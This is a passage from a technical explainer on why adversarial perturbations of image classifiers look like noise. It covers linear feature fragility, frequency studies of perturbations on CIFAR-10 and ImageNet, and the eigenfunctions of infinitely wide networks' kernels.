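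Real classes may not differ in such a disorderly way. Neighbouring pixels in a photograph tend to have similar values, whereas the toy model's values are independent. *Why Does Robustness Reduce Superposition?* (2026) still uses synthetic data structured like the toy model, with a few strong robust features and a larger number of faint non-robust ones. The data was built this way, so it isn't evidence that photographs have the same structure.

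*Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (2014) gives an example with real images, a linear classifier that separates handwritten 3s from 7s with an error rate of 1.6%. The most damaging perturbation raises or lowers each pixel's brightness according to the sign of that pixel's weight, and people can't readily see how the resulting pattern relates to 3s and 7s. Adding this pattern at a quarter of the full brightness range raised the error rate to 99%.

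That pattern looks strange partly because of how it was drawn. *Adversarial Training Versus Weight Decay* (2018) points out that the weights are close to zero in the noisy border, which is three to five pixels wide. Taking the sign turns these negligible weights into full-strength pluses and minuses. An attack based on the weights themselves caused nearly the same error rate with less distortion. When the attack limit applies to each pixel separately, the strongest single step changes every pixel by the full amount, however little that pixel matters, so pictures of such perturbations can look noisier than the features behind them.

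### What makes a linear feature fragile

Goh derived a formula for how much usefulness a linear feature loses under attack. We write the feature as $f(x)=a^\top x/\sigma_a$, where $a$ is the list of weights and $\sigma_a$ is the standard deviation of $a^\top x$ over the data. We assume the pixel values have mean zero, so $f$ has mean zero and variance one, as Ilyas and colleagues require.

Because $f$ is linear, the attacked output $f(x+\delta)$ is just $f(x)+f(\delta)$. The attacker's part doesn't depend on the photograph at all, and the label only decides whether to add or subtract the best $\delta$. So the attack lowers the correlation by a fixed amount:

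$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\inf_{\lVert\delta\rVert\le\varepsilon} y\,f(x+\delta)\Big]=\mathbb{E}[\,y\,f(x)\,]-\varepsilon\,\frac{\lVert a\rVert_*}{\sigma_a}$$

Here $\lVert a\rVert_*$ is the size of the weights. If $\varepsilon$ limits the change to each pixel value separately, $\lVert a\rVert_*$ is the sum of the weights' absolute values. If $\varepsilon$ limits the square root of the summed squared changes, $\lVert a\rVert_*$ is the square root of the summed squared weights. A feature is fragile when it needs large weights to produce a given amount of variation in its output. Doubling all the weights doesn't change how fragile the feature is, because it doubles both $\lVert a\rVert_*$ and $\sigma_a$.

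Applied to the toy model with the attack of 0.36 per value, the formula gives the last column of this table:

| Feature | Accuracy | Accuracy under attack | Correlation | Correlation under attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strong value | 90% | 90% | 0.80 | 0.44 |
| One weak value | 57% | 43% | 0.18 | −0.18 |
| Average of the weak values | nearly 100% | nearly 0% | 0.995 | −0.995 |

The single weak value and the average are both non-robust by the correlation definition. Only the average is non-robust by Tsilivis and Kempe's accuracy definition, because a single weak value still gives the right answer 43% of the time.

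Goh then looked for useful non-robust features in CIFAR-10 photographs of trucks and frogs. The candidates were the singular vectors of the data (later called principal components), which are patterns of pixel weights ranked by how much the photographs vary along them. Each pattern has length 1, so for an attack limited by the root of the summed squares, the penalty is $\varepsilon$ divided by the standard deviation of the photographs along that pattern. Patterns along which the photographs hardly vary are therefore fragile.

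Goh plotted each singular vector's usefulness against its robustness. The fine-grained patterns were less useful and less robust, and vectors that were useful but non-robust were "conspicuously absent". The plot covers only one pair of classes and one way of dividing up the pixels, but it suggests that useful non-robust features in a linear model may exist only as combinations of these vectors.

### Pooling weak features and mixing unlike ones

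Goh built such combinations in two ways. One, which follows the toy model, gives each singular vector below a chosen level of robustness the sign of its correlation with the label, then adds them all up. If $k$ uncorrelated features have variance one and each has correlation $c$ with the label, their sum has standard deviation $\sqrt k$. Rescaling the sum to variance one gives a feature with correlation $c\sqrt k$, so a thousand features with a correlation of 0.02 each would reach 0.63. If the photographs vary equally along all of these patterns, the penalty is the same as for one of them, because the length of the combined weights also grows by a factor of $\sqrt k$ before rescaling. Combining features in this way therefore makes the resulting feature much more useful without making it more robust.

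Goh considered this construction the closest to what Ilyas and colleagues had in mind. It also suggests why the picture looks random. The picture is a sum of many fine patterns, the sign of each pattern depends on its tiny correlation with the label, and nothing in the construction coordinates those signs to form a shape.

The other construction, which exposed the weakness in the correlation definition, blends a robust useful feature with a fragile useless one. Suppose the robust feature has a correlation of 0.8 and a penalty of 0.1, and the fragile one has a correlation of 0 and a penalty of 1. If they are uncorrelated and their weights are at right angles, an equal blend has a correlation of 0.57 and a penalty of 0.71, so its correlation under attack is −0.14.

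In the blend, the fragile part's weights are ten times as large as the robust part's, because the penalty is proportional to the size of the weights. A picture of the blend would show almost nothing but the fragile part's useless pattern. An accurate feature that looks random might therefore get its accuracy from a clear shape too faint to see in the picture.

Blends cannot explain the result of the fixed-shift experiment. As Ilyas and colleagues replied, an attack on a blend would reverse only the useless part and leave the predictive part attached to the wrong label. They agreed with Goh that the field still needs a definition that separates the two constructions. But their answer does not show whether the feature in any given picture is a blend.

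### Filtering out fine detail

The random look of non-robust features is often explained by saying that they are fine detail. Any image is a sum of ripples of different widths. Broad ripples, or low spatial frequencies, carry gradual changes such as a bright sky above dark ground. Narrow ripples, or high frequencies, carry differences between neighbouring pixels. Photographs contain much more low-frequency than high-frequency variation, and people see faint, very fine patterns poorly. By Goh's formula, a pattern is fragile if photographs vary little along it, so fine patterns ought to be fragile as well as hard to see.

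Wang, Wu and colleagues (2019), in *High-frequency Component Helps Explain the Generalization of Convolutional Neural Networks*, split CIFAR-10 images into low-frequency and high-frequency parts. They show eight test images that a network classified correctly from the original and from the barely visible high-frequency part, but incorrectly from the low-frequency part, which looks almost the same as the original. These images were chosen to illustrate the effect, so they don't show how common it is.

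They also trained networks on only one part and tested them on the complete images. Frequencies below the cut-off radius $r$ go into the low part, and the rest go into the high part.

| Cut-off $r$ | Trained on the low part | Trained on the high part |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 61.7% | 20.0% |
| 8 | 71.5% | 9.2% |
| 12 | 75.2% | 10.0% |
| 16 | 77.1% | 12.8% |

The networks trained on high frequencies fitted at least 94% of their training images, but most of them did little or no better than guessing on complete images. This may understate how useful fine detail is, because the test images were full of broad patterns that were absent from the training images.

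Yin, Gontijo Lopes and colleagues (2019) avoided that mismatch in *A Fourier Perspective on Model Robustness in Computer Vision* by applying the same filter in training and testing. On ImageNet, a network that received only high frequencies scored above 50%, although the images were nearly invisible to people until the researchers amplified them. Fine detail therefore contains plenty of information about the label. But a network that received only the very lowest frequencies still scored above 30%, on images that looked like blobs of colour. People can't recognise the object in those either, so a useful pattern can be unreadable to people even when it is coarse.

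Networks can still be fairly accurate without the fine detail, though. Yin and colleagues trained a CIFAR-10 network with a filter that kept only about the lowest 22% of frequencies, and it scored 92.4%. An ordinary network scored 96.3%, and an adversarially trained one scored 87.3%. On ImageNet, a filter that kept about 4% of frequencies lowered accuracy only from 76.2% to 70.8%. If non-robust features were simply fine detail, removing it should have lowered accuracy at least as much as adversarial training did. The comparison is rough, but on CIFAR-10 adversarial training lowered accuracy more than twice as much as the filter did.

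*Natural Jammers* provides more favourable evidence. It tested an ordinary ImageNet network on photographs that the network classified correctly but an adversarially trained network did not. Removing all but the lowest frequencies cut the ordinary network's accuracy on these photographs from 100% to 23.7%. On photographs that both networks had classified correctly, a milder filter cut its accuracy to 85.1%. The gap exaggerates the role of fine detail, because the filters differ and the photographs in the first group are probably harder. Filtering also reduces a network's accuracy more when it is applied only at test time than when the network has trained on filtered images from the start.

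### Where the perturbations lie

Adversarially trained networks have smoother filters than ordinary ones, but the smoothness evidently produces little of their robustness. Wang and colleagues, who had noticed the difference, smoothed the first-layer filters of an ordinary trained network, which makes it less sensitive to differences between neighbouring pixels. If fine detail explained fragility, this should have made the network hard to attack. The strongest smoothing raised accuracy under a projected gradient descent attack of about 8/255 from 0.3% to only 8.6%, compared with 40.3% for adversarial training. It also lowered accuracy on untouched images from 85.6% to 63.1%.

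Yin and colleagues found that the perturbations made for an ordinary CIFAR-10 network were spread about evenly over all frequencies, while those made for an adversarially trained network were concentrated at low frequencies. A random pattern of pluses and minuses also has an even spread, but so does a single white dot on a black background, so an even spread doesn't prove that the perturbations are random. It does mean that they contain broad ripples as well as narrow ones, so blurring an image will not remove all the ripples. When Yin and colleagues added one ripple at a time to test images, the ordinary network made many errors at every frequency except the lowest.

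The balance between high and low frequencies depends on the dataset. In *A Frequency Perspective of Adversarial Robustness*, Maiya, Ehrlich and colleagues (2021) measured which frequencies in a perturbation most affect a network's output. For ordinarily trained CIFAR-10 networks, these were mainly high frequencies. For ImageNet and Tiny ImageNet networks, they were low to middle frequencies, even before adversarial training. The pattern stayed the same when the researchers resized the larger photographs and when they switched to another architecture.

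They also trained networks on images from which they deleted 90% of the lowest quarter of the frequencies. Accuracy fell by about 2% on CIFAR-10, 10% on Tiny ImageNet and 35% on ImageNet. Deleting most of the highest quarter made little difference except on CIFAR-10. People may think of adversarial perturbations as fine noise largely because CIFAR-10 is so popular. The car and aeroplane pictures in the lecture notes also come from CIFAR-10.

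When Maiya and colleagues limit the change to each pixel separately, their attack takes the sign of a pattern, which turns some broad ripples into narrow ones. An attack meant to use only low frequencies therefore contains some fine detail, a problem similar to the noisy border around the handwritten digits. They saw no difference in behaviour when they limited the root of the summed squares instead, so the added detail doesn't explain the difference between datasets.

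Other studies agree that no single frequency range is responsible for adversarial vulnerability. *A Spectral Perspective towards Understanding and Improving Adversarial Robustness* (2023) found CIFAR-10 networks vulnerable to both low- and high-frequency perturbations, and Tiny ImageNet networks mainly to low ones. *Towards a Novel Perspective on Adversarial Examples Driven by Frequency* (2024) used a different decomposition, based on short localised waves, and placed most perturbations in the upper part of the low frequencies. It found this on both CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, which fits poorly with the contrast Maiya and colleagues drew, so the result apparently depends on the choice of decomposition.

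Architecture matters too, as Krishnamachari, Ng and Foo (2023) also found in *Fourier Sensitivity and Regularization of Computer Vision Models*. In *Intriguing Frequency Interpretation of Adversarial Robustness for CNNs and ViTs*, Chen, Yang and colleagues (2025) filtered attacked CIFAR-10 images, keeping only the lowest frequencies at first and then gradually adding higher ones. With only the lowest frequencies, convolutional networks (which scan an image with small filters) did equally well on attacked and untouched images. As higher frequencies were added, their accuracy on the attacked images rose to about 40% and then fell to zero. Vision transformers, which divide an image into patches and compare them, were already 10 to 20 percentage points less accurate on attacked images at the lowest frequencies. The same photographs and the same kind of attack thus produce coarser harmful patterns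 for vision transformers than for convolutional networks.

### Whether coarse patterns cause robustness

A weaker version of the account remains, in which robust networks are robust because they rely more on coarser patterns. Shao, Ren and colleagues (2026) tested it in *Dissociating spatial frequency reliance from adversarial robustness advantages*, using networks that an earlier project had trained to match recordings of human brain activity. This training makes networks harder to attack. The researchers estimated which frequencies each network relied on by measuring the frequencies of the perturbations that fooled it.

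The more robust networks relied less on the range from 56 to 112 ripples per image and more on the range from 28 to 56, which other research has found essential for human object recognition. The rank correlation between robustness and reliance on the 28-to-56 range was 0.98. Reliance on patterns with fewer than 3.5 ripples per image also rose with robustness, with a correlation of 0.87.

Shao and colleagues then trained new networks to favour these ranges by scrambling all other frequencies in 30% or 50% of the training images. Favouring the middle range made networks less robust, and favouring it more strongly reduced robustness further. Favouring the low range helped a little at best, even though it shifted the networks' reliance much further than the brain recordings had. Favouring both ranges together also left the networks less robust than ordinary training did.

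So the near-perfect correlation between frequency and robustness was not causal. Shao and colleagues suggest that a frequency range only specifies which part of the image's spectrum a network uses, and that the network may still learn fragile patterns within that range. This fits the toy model, in which a plain grey square, the coarsest possible pattern, is exactly as fragile as static.

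## The mathematics of kernel eigenfunctions and their order

The principal components of the training images give a linear classifier a list of features. Kernel theory gives a similar list for infinitely wide networks, the kernel's eigenfunctions, sorted by eigenvalue. The car and aeroplane pictures in the lecture notes are labelled by their positions in this list, so their meaning depends partly on what the order measures.

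### Splitting a prediction into kernel features

Let $X$ stand for the $n$ training images and $Y$ for the list of their labels, each +1 or −1. The list $\Theta(x,X)$ holds the similarities between an image $x$ and every training image, and $\Theta(X,X)$ is the Gram matrix. If an infinitely wide network starts with an output of zero and trains to the end on squared error, its prediction is

$$f(x)=\Theta(x,X)^\top\,\Theta(X,X)^{-1}\,Y$$

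Tsilivis and Kempe split this prediction with the eigenvectors $v_i$ of the Gram matrix, scaled to length 1. The eigenvectors are at right angles to one another, which gives simple expressions for the matrix and its inverse:

$$\Theta(X,X)=\sum_{i=1}^n\lambda_i\,v_iv_i^\top,\qquad \Theta(X,X)^{-1}=\sum_{i=1}^n\lambda_i^{-1}\,v_iv_i^\top$$

Putting the second expression into the prediction turns it into a sum of $n$ kernel features:

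$$f(x)=\sum_{i=1}^n f_i(x),\qquad f_i(x)=\lambda_i^{-1}\,\Theta(x,X)^\top v_i\,v_i^\top Y$$

The sum is exact as long as no eigenvalue is zero. The invented Gram matrix for two cars and an aeroplane is small enough to check this by hand. The labels are +1 for the cars and −1 for the aeroplane. Suppose a new picture has similarities of 0.6, 0.5 and 0.1 to the three training pictures.

| Eigenvector | Eigenvalue | $v_i^\top Y$ | Feature on car A, car B, aeroplane | Feature on the new picture |
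|---|---|---|---|---|
| (2, 2, 1)/3 | 1.8 | 1 | 0.67, 0.67, 0.33 | 0.43 |
| (1, 1, −4)/√18 | 0.9 | 1.41 | 0.33, 0.33, −1.33 | 0.26 |
| (1, −1, 0)/√2 | 0.3 | 0 | 0, 0, 0 | 0 |
| Sum | | | 1, 1, −1 | 0.69 |

The features add up to the correct labels on the training pictures. On the new picture they add up to 0.69, the same value as the undivided formula, so the machine classifies it as a car.

Each kernel feature is an eigenfunction multiplied by one number:

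$$f_i(x)=(v_i^\top Y)\,\varphi_i(x),\qquad \varphi_i(x)=\lambda_i^{-1}\,\Theta(x,X)^\top v_i$$

On the training images, $\varphi_i$ returns the entries of $v_i$, because multiplying $v_i$ by the Gram matrix only scales it by $\lambda_i$. On any other image, $\varphi_i$ returns the value of the extension described earlier. The number $v_i^\top Y$ measures how well the eigenvector matches the labels.

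The labels affect a kernel feature only through a single number, its weight, which can brighten, dim or reverse the feature's gradient picture but can't change the pattern. If the same photographs were relabelled as "taken by day" and "taken by night" and the same kernel were trained on the new labels, each gradient picture would keep its pattern. When a picture looks random, its pattern therefore comes from the kernel and the unlabelled images.

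With ten classes, $v_i^\top Y$ consists of ten numbers, and the feature multiplies all of them by the same $\varphi_i(x)$. The class with the largest number gets the highest score if $\varphi_i(x)$ is positive, and the class with the smallest number gets it if $\varphi_i(x)$ is negative. A single kernel feature can therefore predict only two of the ten classes, so its accuracy cannot exceed 20% if the classes are equally common. Tsilivis and Kempe also tested features on all ten MNIST digits, where this limit applies almost exactly.

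### The index and the order of learning

In the car and aeroplane task, the index runs from 1 for the largest eigenvalue to 10,000 for the smallest. In an infinitely wide network, this is also the order of learning. Cagnetta and colleagues derive it from the equation for training in very small steps, where $\eta$ is the learning rate and $f_t(X)$ is the list of outputs on the training images at time $t$:

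$$\frac{d}{dt}f_t(X)=-\eta\,\Theta(X,X)\,\big(f_t(X)-Y\big)$$

The Gram matrix multiplies the part of the error along $v_i$ by $\lambda_i$ and does not mix it with the other parts. Each part therefore shrinks at its own rate, in proportion to $e^{-\eta\lambda_i t}$. Since the output starts at zero, the prediction at time $t$ is

$$f_t(x)=\sum_{i=1}^n\big(1-e^{-\eta\lambda_i t}\big)\,f_i(x)$$

The factor in brackets rises from 0 to 1 and reaches one half when $t=0.69/(\eta\lambda_i)$. In the three-picture example with $\eta=1$, the network has learned 83% of the first feature and 59% of the second by $t=1$. A feature with an eigenvalue a thousand times smaller takes a thousand times longer to learn. A higher learning rate speeds up every feature equally, but Cagnetta and colleagues put the maximum learning rate at $2/\lambda_1$, so the largest eigenvalue limits how fast the network can learn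 the feature with the smallest.

While $\eta\lambda_i t$ is small, the factor is roughly equal to it, so features with small eigenvalues contribute little to the output of a network that stops training early. Such a feature can still be accurate when tested alone, because its accuracy depends only on its sign, and multiplying it by 0.001 leaves the sign unchanged.

Eigenvalues depend on the kernel and the images but not on the labels, so they do not rank features by usefulness. In the three-picture example, the second feature separates the cars from the aeroplane and the first does not. Eigenvalues also do not rank features by readability, because their definition does not take into account what people recognise.

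### The linear kernel by hand

For the linear kernel, the similarity of two images is their inner product: multiply matching pixel values and add up the results. Take four images with two pixels each, (2, 2), (−2, −2), (1, −1) and (−1, 1), where the values are differences from the average image. The Gram matrix is

$$\begin{pmatrix}8&-8&0&0\\-8&8&0&0\\0&0&2&-2\\0&0&-2&2\end{pmatrix}$$

Its first eigenvector is (1, −1, 0, 0)/√2, with eigenvalue 16, and its second is (0, 0, 1, −1)/√2, with eigenvalue 4. The other two eigenvalues are zero. Putting these into the formula for $\varphi_i$ gives

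$$\varphi_1(x)=0.18\,(x_1+x_2),\qquad \varphi_2(x)=0.35\,(x_1-x_2)$$

The gradient picture of the first eigenfunction has two equally bright pixels, and the picture for the second has one light pixel and one dark pixel. These pictures show the two principal components of the images. The first is overall brightness, along which the images vary most, and the second is the contrast between neighbouring pixels. The second eigenfunction is twice as steep, so an input change of the same size can change its output twice as much.

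The same happens with any number of pixels. Let $u_i$ be the $i$-th principal component, scaled to length 1, and $\gamma_i$ the variance of the images along it. Then

$$\lambda_i=n\gamma_i,\qquad \varphi_i(x)=\frac{u_i^\top x}{\sqrt{n\gamma_i}},\qquad \nabla\varphi_i(x)=\frac{u_i}{\sqrt{n\gamma_i}}$$

The gradient picture is the principal component, and it is the same for every photograph. The index ranks components by how much the images vary along them.

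A linear kernel can't produce all 10,000 features. Each CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 values, so at most 3,072 eigenvalues are above zero, and the formula breaks down when an eigenvalue is zero. A picture from index 5,000 must therefore come from a nonlinear kernel, and it may differ from one photograph to another.

For nonlinear kernels, a bound replaces the exact link between eigenvalue and steepness. It follows from the formula for $\varphi_i$ and the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality:

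$$|\varphi_i(x+\delta)-\varphi_i(x)|\;\le\;\frac{D}{\sqrt{\lambda_i}},\qquad D^2=\Theta(x,x)+\Theta(x+\delta,x+\delta)-2\,\Theta(x,x+\delta)$$

Here $D$ is the kernel distance between the original and the changed image. An eigenfunction with a large eigenvalue must change slowly, while one with a small eigenvalue can change quickly but need not. This fits Tsilivis and Kempe's finding that robust features tend to have large eigenvalues.

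They also associate robust features with low-frequency functions. Frequency here describes how quickly a function's output changes as the image changes, not the width of ripples within an image. Every eigenfunction of a linear kernel is a linear function, even if its picture shows very fine ripples.

### How many components survive an attack of 8/255

The linear case shows which components an attacker can reverse at the usual limit. With pixel values scaled to run from 0 to 1, a change of at most 8/255 per value can move an image's projection on a component $u$ by at most

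$$\frac{8}{255}\sum_{j=1}^{3072}|u_j|$$

If all 3,072 entries have the same magnitude, each is $1/\sqrt{3072}$, or 0.018, and the maximum shift is 1.74. If the entries follow a bell curve, the maximum shift is about 1.39. A component concentrated on fewer pixels is harder to shift, and one concentrated on a single pixel value can shift by only 0.03.

The effect of this shift depends on the spread of the photographs' projections, as in Goh's formula. If the projections follow a bell curve whose standard deviation equals the shift, the attacker can reverse the sign for 68% of photographs. If the standard deviation is much smaller, the attacker can reverse it for nearly all of them.

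Prach and Lampert (2024), in *Intriguing Properties of Robust Classification*, measured how the variance of CIFAR-10 is divided among its components. A CIFAR-10 pixel value has a standard deviation of about 0.25, so the total variance is about 3,072 × 0.25², or 192. That converts their shares into typical standard deviations:

| Components | Share of variance | Typical standard deviation of each |
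|---|---|---|
| 1 to 16 | about 72% | 2.9 |
| 17 to 512 | about 26% | 0.32 |
| 513 to 3,072 | about 2% | 0.04 |

A component needs about 1% of the total variance to reach a standard deviation of 1.4. The first 16 components leave only 28% for the rest, so at most about 45 of the 3,072 can reach 1.4. For the last 2,560, the possible shift is about 35 times the typical standard deviation if the component is spread over the whole image, and still about 11 times if it is concentrated on a tenth of the pixel values.

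The fragile components are still useful in combination. Prach and Lampert found that classifiers restricted to the first 16 components did poorly on new images, while classifiers that received everything except the first 512 components predicted the label well on ordinary images, but not robustly. Directions with small eigenvalues therefore contain a lot of information about the label. These classifiers combined many components, so the result doesn't show that any single late component is accurate.

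Prach and Lampert also constructed data in which the most useful feature has the smallest eigenvalue. For 10,000 training examples, they used 21 values per example. The first 20 are +1 or −1 at random, and an arbitrary fixed rule assigns a label to each of the roughly one million combinations. The last value is a tiny number with the same sign as the label. With a linear kernel, the first 20 values account for the large eigenvalues and the last value for the smallest. The last value predicts the label perfectly, but for a typical rule, none of the first 20 predicts it on its own.

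A robust classifier exists for this data, because anyone who knows the rule can apply it to the first 20 values. But 10,000 examples cover less than 1% of their possible combinations. Prach and Lampert prove that, averaged over all possible rules, no learning method trained on that many examples classifies more than 51% of inputs correctly under attack.

### How closely the features can match the labels

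Divide $v_i^\top Y$ by $\sqrt n$ to get a correlation $r_i$ between an eigenvector and the labels. (It equals the ordinary correlation when the eigenvector's entries average zero and the classes are balanced.) The eigenvectors form a complete set of directions at right angles, so Pythagoras's theorem gives

$$\sum_{i=1}^n r_i^2=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^n\big(v_i^\top Y\big)^2=\frac{\lVert Y\rVert^2}{n}=1$$

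In the three-picture example, the squared correlations are 1/3, 2/3 and 0. With 10,000 training images, at most four eigenvectors can have a correlation of 0.5 or more, and at most 100 can reach 0.1. If a feature's scores follow a bell curve of the same width in each class, a correlation of 0.5 gives about 72% accuracy and a correlation of 0.1 gives about 54%. Under that assumption, only a few of the 10,000 features can be very accurate on the training images. Without it, the limit on accuracy is looser, because a feature may have the right sign on most images and still correlate weakly if its largest scores have the wrong sign.

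The rule does not apply to new images, where the eigenfunctions need not be orthogonal, so several could follow the same pattern and all be accurate. An eigenfunction may also match the training labels by accident and be inaccurate on new images. The squared correlations with the training labels sum to one even when the labels are randomly shuffled. Each feature's correlation with these labels is also never negative, because the factor $v_i^\top Y$ flips the sign of any eigenvector that correlates negatively with them.

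Tsilivis and Kempe avoided this problem by measuring accuracy on held-out images, but chance still matters when there are thousands of features to choose from. On 2,000 held-out images, the best of 10,000 features with no predictive power would score about 54%, so a feature needs to score clearly higher than that to give good evidence that it is predictive.

Eigenvalues do help predict what a kernel machine learns about new images. Karkada, Turnbull and colleagues (2025), in *Predicting Kernel Regression Learning Curves from Only Raw Data Statistics*, use an approximate theory for this. The eigenvalues in the theory belong to the kernel averaged over all possible images, not just the training set. If the machine fits its training labels exactly, it recovers a fraction of the correct function's part along each eigenfunction:

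$$\frac{\lambda_i}{\lambda_i+\kappa},\qquad\text{with }\kappa\text{ set so that}\quad \sum_i\frac{\lambda_i}{\lambda_i+\kappa}=n$$

The number of training images limits how much the machine can learn in total. Each eigenfunction with an eigenvalue far above $\kappa$ uses up nearly one image's worth of that limit, and the machine learns little of those with eigenvalues far below $\kappa$. A larger training set lowers $\kappa$, so the machine can learn more eigenfunctions.

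### Eigenfunctions as polynomials of principal components

Karkada and colleagues found that the eigenfunctions of an infinitely wide network's kernel can be close to simple formulas, even though the kernel is not linear. Their result applies to rotation-invariant kernels, which depend only on the lengths of the two images and their inner product. These include the tangent kernels of fully connected networks, in which every unit receives every pixel, but not those of convolutional networks, where it matters which pixels are neighbours.

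First rescale the projection on each principal component to have variance one, so that $z_i=u_i^\top x/\sqrt{\gamma_i}$. The Hermite polynomials are a standard sequence that begins

$$h_0(z)=1,\quad h_1(z)=z,\quad h_2(z)=\frac{z^2-1}{\sqrt2},\quad h_3(z)=\frac{z^3-3z}{\sqrt6}$$

If $z$ follows a bell curve with mean zero and variance one, these polynomials are uncorrelated with one another. Each predicted eigenfunction is a product of them. A list of whole numbers $\alpha=(\alpha_1,\dots,\alpha_d)$ gives the degree used for each of the $d$ components, and $|\alpha|$ is the sum of the list:

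$$\varphi_\alpha(x)=\prod_{i=1}^d h_{\alpha_i}(z_i),\qquad \lambda_\alpha=c_{|\alpha|}\prod_{i=1}^d\gamma_i^{\alpha_i}$$

The numbers $c_0,c_1,c_2,\dots$ depend on the kernel and the typical length of an image. They come from writing the kernel as a power series in the inner product, $\sum_\ell \frac{c_\ell}{\ell!}(x^\top x')^\ell$.

The power series also explains the polynomials. When the data are small compared with the kernel's scale, each term is much smaller than the one before. The constant term gives the first eigenfunction, which is constant, and the next term gives the principal components. The squared term would give $z^2$, but $z^2$ has a positive average, so it overlaps with the constant. Subtracting the overlap leaves $z^2-1$, and higher powers follow in the same way.

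With invented variances $\gamma_1=0.3$, $\gamma_2=0.1$ and $\gamma_{100}=0.001$, and every $c_\ell$ equal to 1, part of the list would be:

| Eigenfunction | Eigenvalue | Components in its gradient picture |
|---|---|---|
| $1$ | 1 | none |
| $z_1$ | 0.3 | $u_1$ |
| $z_2$ | 0.1 | $u_2$ |
| $(z_1^2-1)/\sqrt2$ | 0.09 | $u_1$, with a strength that depends on the photograph |
| $z_1z_2$ | 0.03 | $u_1$ and $u_2$, in a mixture that depends on the photograph |
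| $z_{100}$ | 0.001 | $u_{100}$ |
| $z_1z_{100}$ | 0.0003 | mostly $u_{100}$, in a mixture that depends on the photograph |

A product of two broad patterns can therefore come well before a single fine pattern. An eigenfunction late in the order may contain a fine pattern, a complicated combination of broad ones, or both.

### How well the formula holds

Karkada and colleagues compared the formula with eigenvalues and eigenfunctions computed directly from kernel matrices. They tested a Gaussian kernel on artificial bell-curve data and on CIFAR-5m, a set of millions of synthetic images made to resemble CIFAR-10. They tested the Laplace kernel on photographs of house numbers, and the tangent kernel of a fully connected network on small ImageNet pictures. The eigenvalues and eigenfunctions agreed well with the formula in all four cases.

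Measured eigenfunctions agree with the predicted ones if each overlaps mainly with predicted eigenfunctions of similar eigenvalue. The researchers compared groups because individual eigenvectors with nearly equal eigenvalues are not well defined. If two eigenvalues are exactly equal, any mixture of their eigenvectors is also an eigenvector, and which ones the computer returns is arbitrary.

The tangent-kernel test also involved favourable preparation. The researchers first made the variances of the components more equal and rescaled every image to the same length. They set the variance of the network's random starting biases to three times that of its weights, which has a similar effect to widening a Gaussian kernel. The preparation matters because the formula treats images as if they all had nearly the same length. That holds best when many components share the variance, which the effective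 dimension measures:

$$d_{\text{eff}}=\frac{\big(\sum_i\gamma_i\big)^2}{\sum_i\gamma_i^2}$$

It was about 40 for the prepared ImageNet pictures but only about 9 for unprepared CIFAR-5m images. A value around 20 was usually enough for the Laplace kernel, and the researchers describe the tangent kernel as particularly sensitive to a low value. The Gaussian kernel does not need a high value, so the formula's success with that kernel on CIFAR-5m does not guarantee that it works for a tangent kernel on unprepared CIFAR-10 pictures.

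The formula also fails when the kernel is too narrow for the data or when the components are far from bell curves. It did worse on simpler datasets, because their leading components look less like bell curves. Its accuracy fell progressively from CIFAR-10 to house numbers, MNIST digits and a table of mushroom characteristics.

For real images, the formula is a conjecture supported by measurement. Karkada and colleagues proved it for normally distributed data in two limiting cases: very wide Gaussian kernels, and kernels whose coefficients $c_\ell$ fall very quickly. Rizzi, Wortsman Zurich and Loureiro (2026), in *Learning between the peaks*, proved the eigenvalue part for polynomial kernels on normally distributed data as the effective dimension goes to infinity. When a few components hold most of the variance, an earlier proof they cite shows only that each eigenvalue is within a constant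 factor of the formula's prediction.

The predicted order may also matter for networks whose kernels change during training. Karkada and colleagues trained three-layer networks of this kind, each on a single Hermite polynomial. Training time grew as $\lambda^{-1/2}$ instead of the $\lambda^{-1}$ expected for a fixed kernel, so the order was the same but the gaps between training times were smaller. Since each network learned only one polynomial, the experiment measures how hard each one is to learn on its own, not the order in which a single network learns several.

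### What early and late gradient pictures should look like

The formula suggests what to expect from gradient pictures, although this is an inference and not something Karkada and colleagues tested. The gradient of a Hermite eigenfunction is always a weighted sum of the principal components that appear in it. For the product of two components,

$$\nabla(z_iz_j)=\frac{z_j}{\sqrt{\gamma_i}}\,u_i+\frac{z_i}{\sqrt{\gamma_j}}\,u_j$$

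The weights depend on the photograph through $z_i$ and $z_j$, and they favour the component with the smaller variance. With the invented variances above, a photograph with $z_1=z_{100}=1$ would give $u_{100}$ about 17 times the weight of $u_1$. A picture of this feature would show almost only the fine pattern, even though the broad one matters just as much to the output.

Early pictures should show broad patterns, because photographs vary most along broad components. *A Tour of Visualization Techniques for Computer Vision Datasets* (2022) reports that, in a collection of cropped object images, the first five components were all coarse patterns and together explained about 40% of the variance. The first separated dark images from bright ones. People could probably describe such pictures, but they would show light, colour and large gradients rather than wheels or wings. The first picture may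 be an exception, because its eigenfunction is nearly constant and its gradient is therefore close to zero. A drawing program that stretches this picture to full brightness would only amplify small departures from the formula.

Pictures of later eigenfunctions should look much less orderly. Some would show a single fine component, which might still be a regular ripple. But products of components are far more numerous, since the first 100 components alone give 5,050 degree-two polynomials. Many of these pictures should therefore be mixtures that change from one photograph to the next.

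Near-ties between eigenvalues would make the patterns look more disordered. If hundreds of eigenfunctions have almost the same eigenvalue, the computed eigenvectors may be arbitrary mixtures of them, and a sum of many ripples with unrelated signs looks like static. Karkada and colleagues also found that a finite sample distorts the eigenvectors with the smallest eigenvalues. With 10,000 images, these are the features near index 10,000, so their patterns could depend heavily on which photographs were in the training set.

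Researchers could separate these causes by drawing the same feature for different photographs, and again after replacing the training images with others from the same classes. If the picture changes with the photograph, the feature is nonlinear. If it changes with the training images, the pattern depends partly on the sample. A fine component that images of this kind reliably share should remain through both changes.

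## Pictures of eigenfunctions from infinitely wide networks

Tsilivis and Kempe computed the kernel features for two image tasks, tested each one as a classifier and drew some of them.

### Testing and drawing each feature

Tsilivis and Kempe used the tangent kernels of seven infinitely wide networks, five of them fully connected with different depths and two convolutional. A software library supplies formulas for these kernels, so they didn't train any networks for this part of the work. The main task was to separate 5,000 cars from 5,000 aeroplanes in CIFAR-10, and the other was to recognise all ten MNIST digits. The number of MNIST training images is 50,000 in the main text but 10,000 in the supplement.

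They measured each feature's usefulness as its accuracy on held-out images. To measure robustness, they attacked the same images in a single step aimed at the feature and measured its accuracy again. The attack could change each pixel by at most 8/255 of the full brightness range for CIFAR-10 and 0.3 of it for MNIST. If a feature is a weighted sum of pixels, one step finds the worst permitted change. For other features, a stronger attack might do more damage, so their true robustness may be lower than measured.

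For a photograph $x$, a feature's gradient picture shows the values of

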